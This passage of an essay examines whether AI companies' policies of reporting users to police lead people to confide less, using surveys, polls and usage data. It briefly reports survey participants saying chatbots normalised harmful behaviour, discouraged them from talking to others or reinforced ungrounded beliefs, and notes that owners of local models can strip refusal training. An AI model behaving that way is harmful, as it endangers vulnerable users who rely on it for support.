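Knowing more doesn't necessarily lead people to write less. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and on average users doubted that the conversations would stay private. Yet 47% discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. In *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing firm Exploding Topics, about two-thirds said privacy concerns wouldn't make them use AI less, though they might be more careful. Being more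 careful could include the silence that Diab fears.

Chatbots also encourage people to talk. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A user may decide to be careful and later forget.

Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they showed people scenarios where a company shared their ChatGPT history, varying who received it and why. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a government agency) nor the purpose (advertising or fighting terrorism) made a detectable difference. People objected less if they had consented in advance or if the data was anonymous. A referral can't be anonymous, but a company can tell users clearly beforehand that it may contact the police. This would be fairer to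 users, though it would also frighten more of them than a policy few people have read.

The best evidence on people in crisis comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 US adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. When asked why they had turned to AI, 21% said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that being hospitalized would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. People with such fears might well stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought doing so could lead to the same consequences.

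The participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. People who hadn't had suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or connected the user to a human. Those with two or more signs of high risk showed almost no preference for them. So the people intervention is meant to protect were the least keen on it, as Diab's argument predicts.

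Holding back could do these people serious harm. About one in six participants used no support except AI, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. But more than half of all participants said that a chatbot had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The survey covers only self-harm and only people who still use AI for support, so it can't show how many people have already stopped, or how someone with violent thoughts would react.

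### What the public says it wants

Most Canadians favour a legal duty to report. A month after the Tumbler Ridge attack, the Angus Reid Institute, a polling organisation, asked 4,005 adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to tell the authorities when a user discusses illegal or potentially illegal topics. According to *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), 32% said yes even if the activity was only potentially illegal, 45% said yes if it was illegal, 9% said no and 15% were unsure.

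Companies would struggle to follow the option that the 45% chose, because a reviewer often can't tell whether a user has done anything illegal. Even telling a chatbot that you want to kill someone may not be a crime. The question also didn't limit reports to violence, so read literally, it would include users who ask about buying cannabis or evading tax.

Support was much higher among older people. Among men, 17% of those aged 18 to 34 wanted companies to report potentially illegal activity, compared with 43% of those aged 55 and over. Among women, the figures were 25% and 46%. Younger people probably use chatbots more, so a reporting duty would affect them most.

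The Canadian business news site The Logic asked its subscribers a narrower question, about suspected imminent violence. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) reports that 77% supported a duty to report and 10% opposed it, although less than 1% greatly trusted tech companies with their data. These subscribers aren't typical Canadians, but the result shows that people can distrust the companies and still want them to call the police.

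Neither poll shows how people will behave. Respondents were probably thinking of someone else's conversations, and a person can support reporting murderers but still stop telling ChatGPT about their own dark thoughts.

### ChatGPT kept growing

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half between October 2025 and September 2026, despite months of news about Tumbler Ridge and about arrests that began with OpenAI's reports. This suggests that the referral policy, which OpenAI announced in August 2025, did not drive users away in large numbers. The share of US adults who use chatbots also rose, from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys.

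This is good evidence against a mass departure, but almost no evidence about whether people held back. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up less than 2% of ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025. If they had all disappeared, the number of weekly users might not have changed, because people who stopped confiding could have kept using ChatGPT for recipes and homework. Users who had never heard of the policy also had no reason to change what they shared.

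OpenAI could check directly whether users hold back. Its software already sorts conversations by topic, so it could use Penney's method to see whether conversations about violent or suicidal thoughts declined after August 2025 or after the Tumbler Ridge news, compared with conversations about cooking. Changes to the product could also affect what people discuss, which would make the cause of any decline harder to identify.

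OpenAI could get more convincing evidence from an experiment that shows randomly chosen users a plain notice that it may tell the police about threats to others, then checks whether they confide less than other users. The experiment might discourage a few people from seeking help, but the policy itself might too, and nobody is currently measuring whether it does.

### Models that run at home

Users who don't want a company to read their chats can also run an open model on their own computer. No company sees these conversations, so none can flag them, refer them to the police or hand them over under a warrant. The police would have to seize the computer to read them. Tran and colleagues note that privacy concerns have already led organisations in medicine and journalism to adopt open models, but there don't seem to be good figures on how many individuals have done so.

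The people most likely to switch have technical skill and a reason to hide, as a careful attacker would. A frightened teenager with a phone is much less likely to switch. So the shift could take some of the most dangerous users out of review while leaving nearly all the harmless ones in, which would raise the share of referrals that are false alarms.

Users who switch to a model running at home also lose other safeguards. The model won't alert a parent or a trusted contact, and its owner can often remove the training that makes it refuse to help with an attack. If the referral policy drives a would-be attacker from ChatGPT to such a model, the police lose a possible warning and the attacker may get better instructions.

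Other services fall in between. DuckDuckGo offers anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so even if someone noticed a threat, it could be hard to find out who wrote it.

How many people switch to another AI model to avoid being reported will depend partly on whether the law requires every company to report. While companies set their own policies, a user who dislikes OpenAI's can move to a competitor that reports less, and a court can still order that competitor to hand over the conversations. If a law made every company report, the main way to avoid it would be to run a model at home, and a court could not get those conversations from a company.
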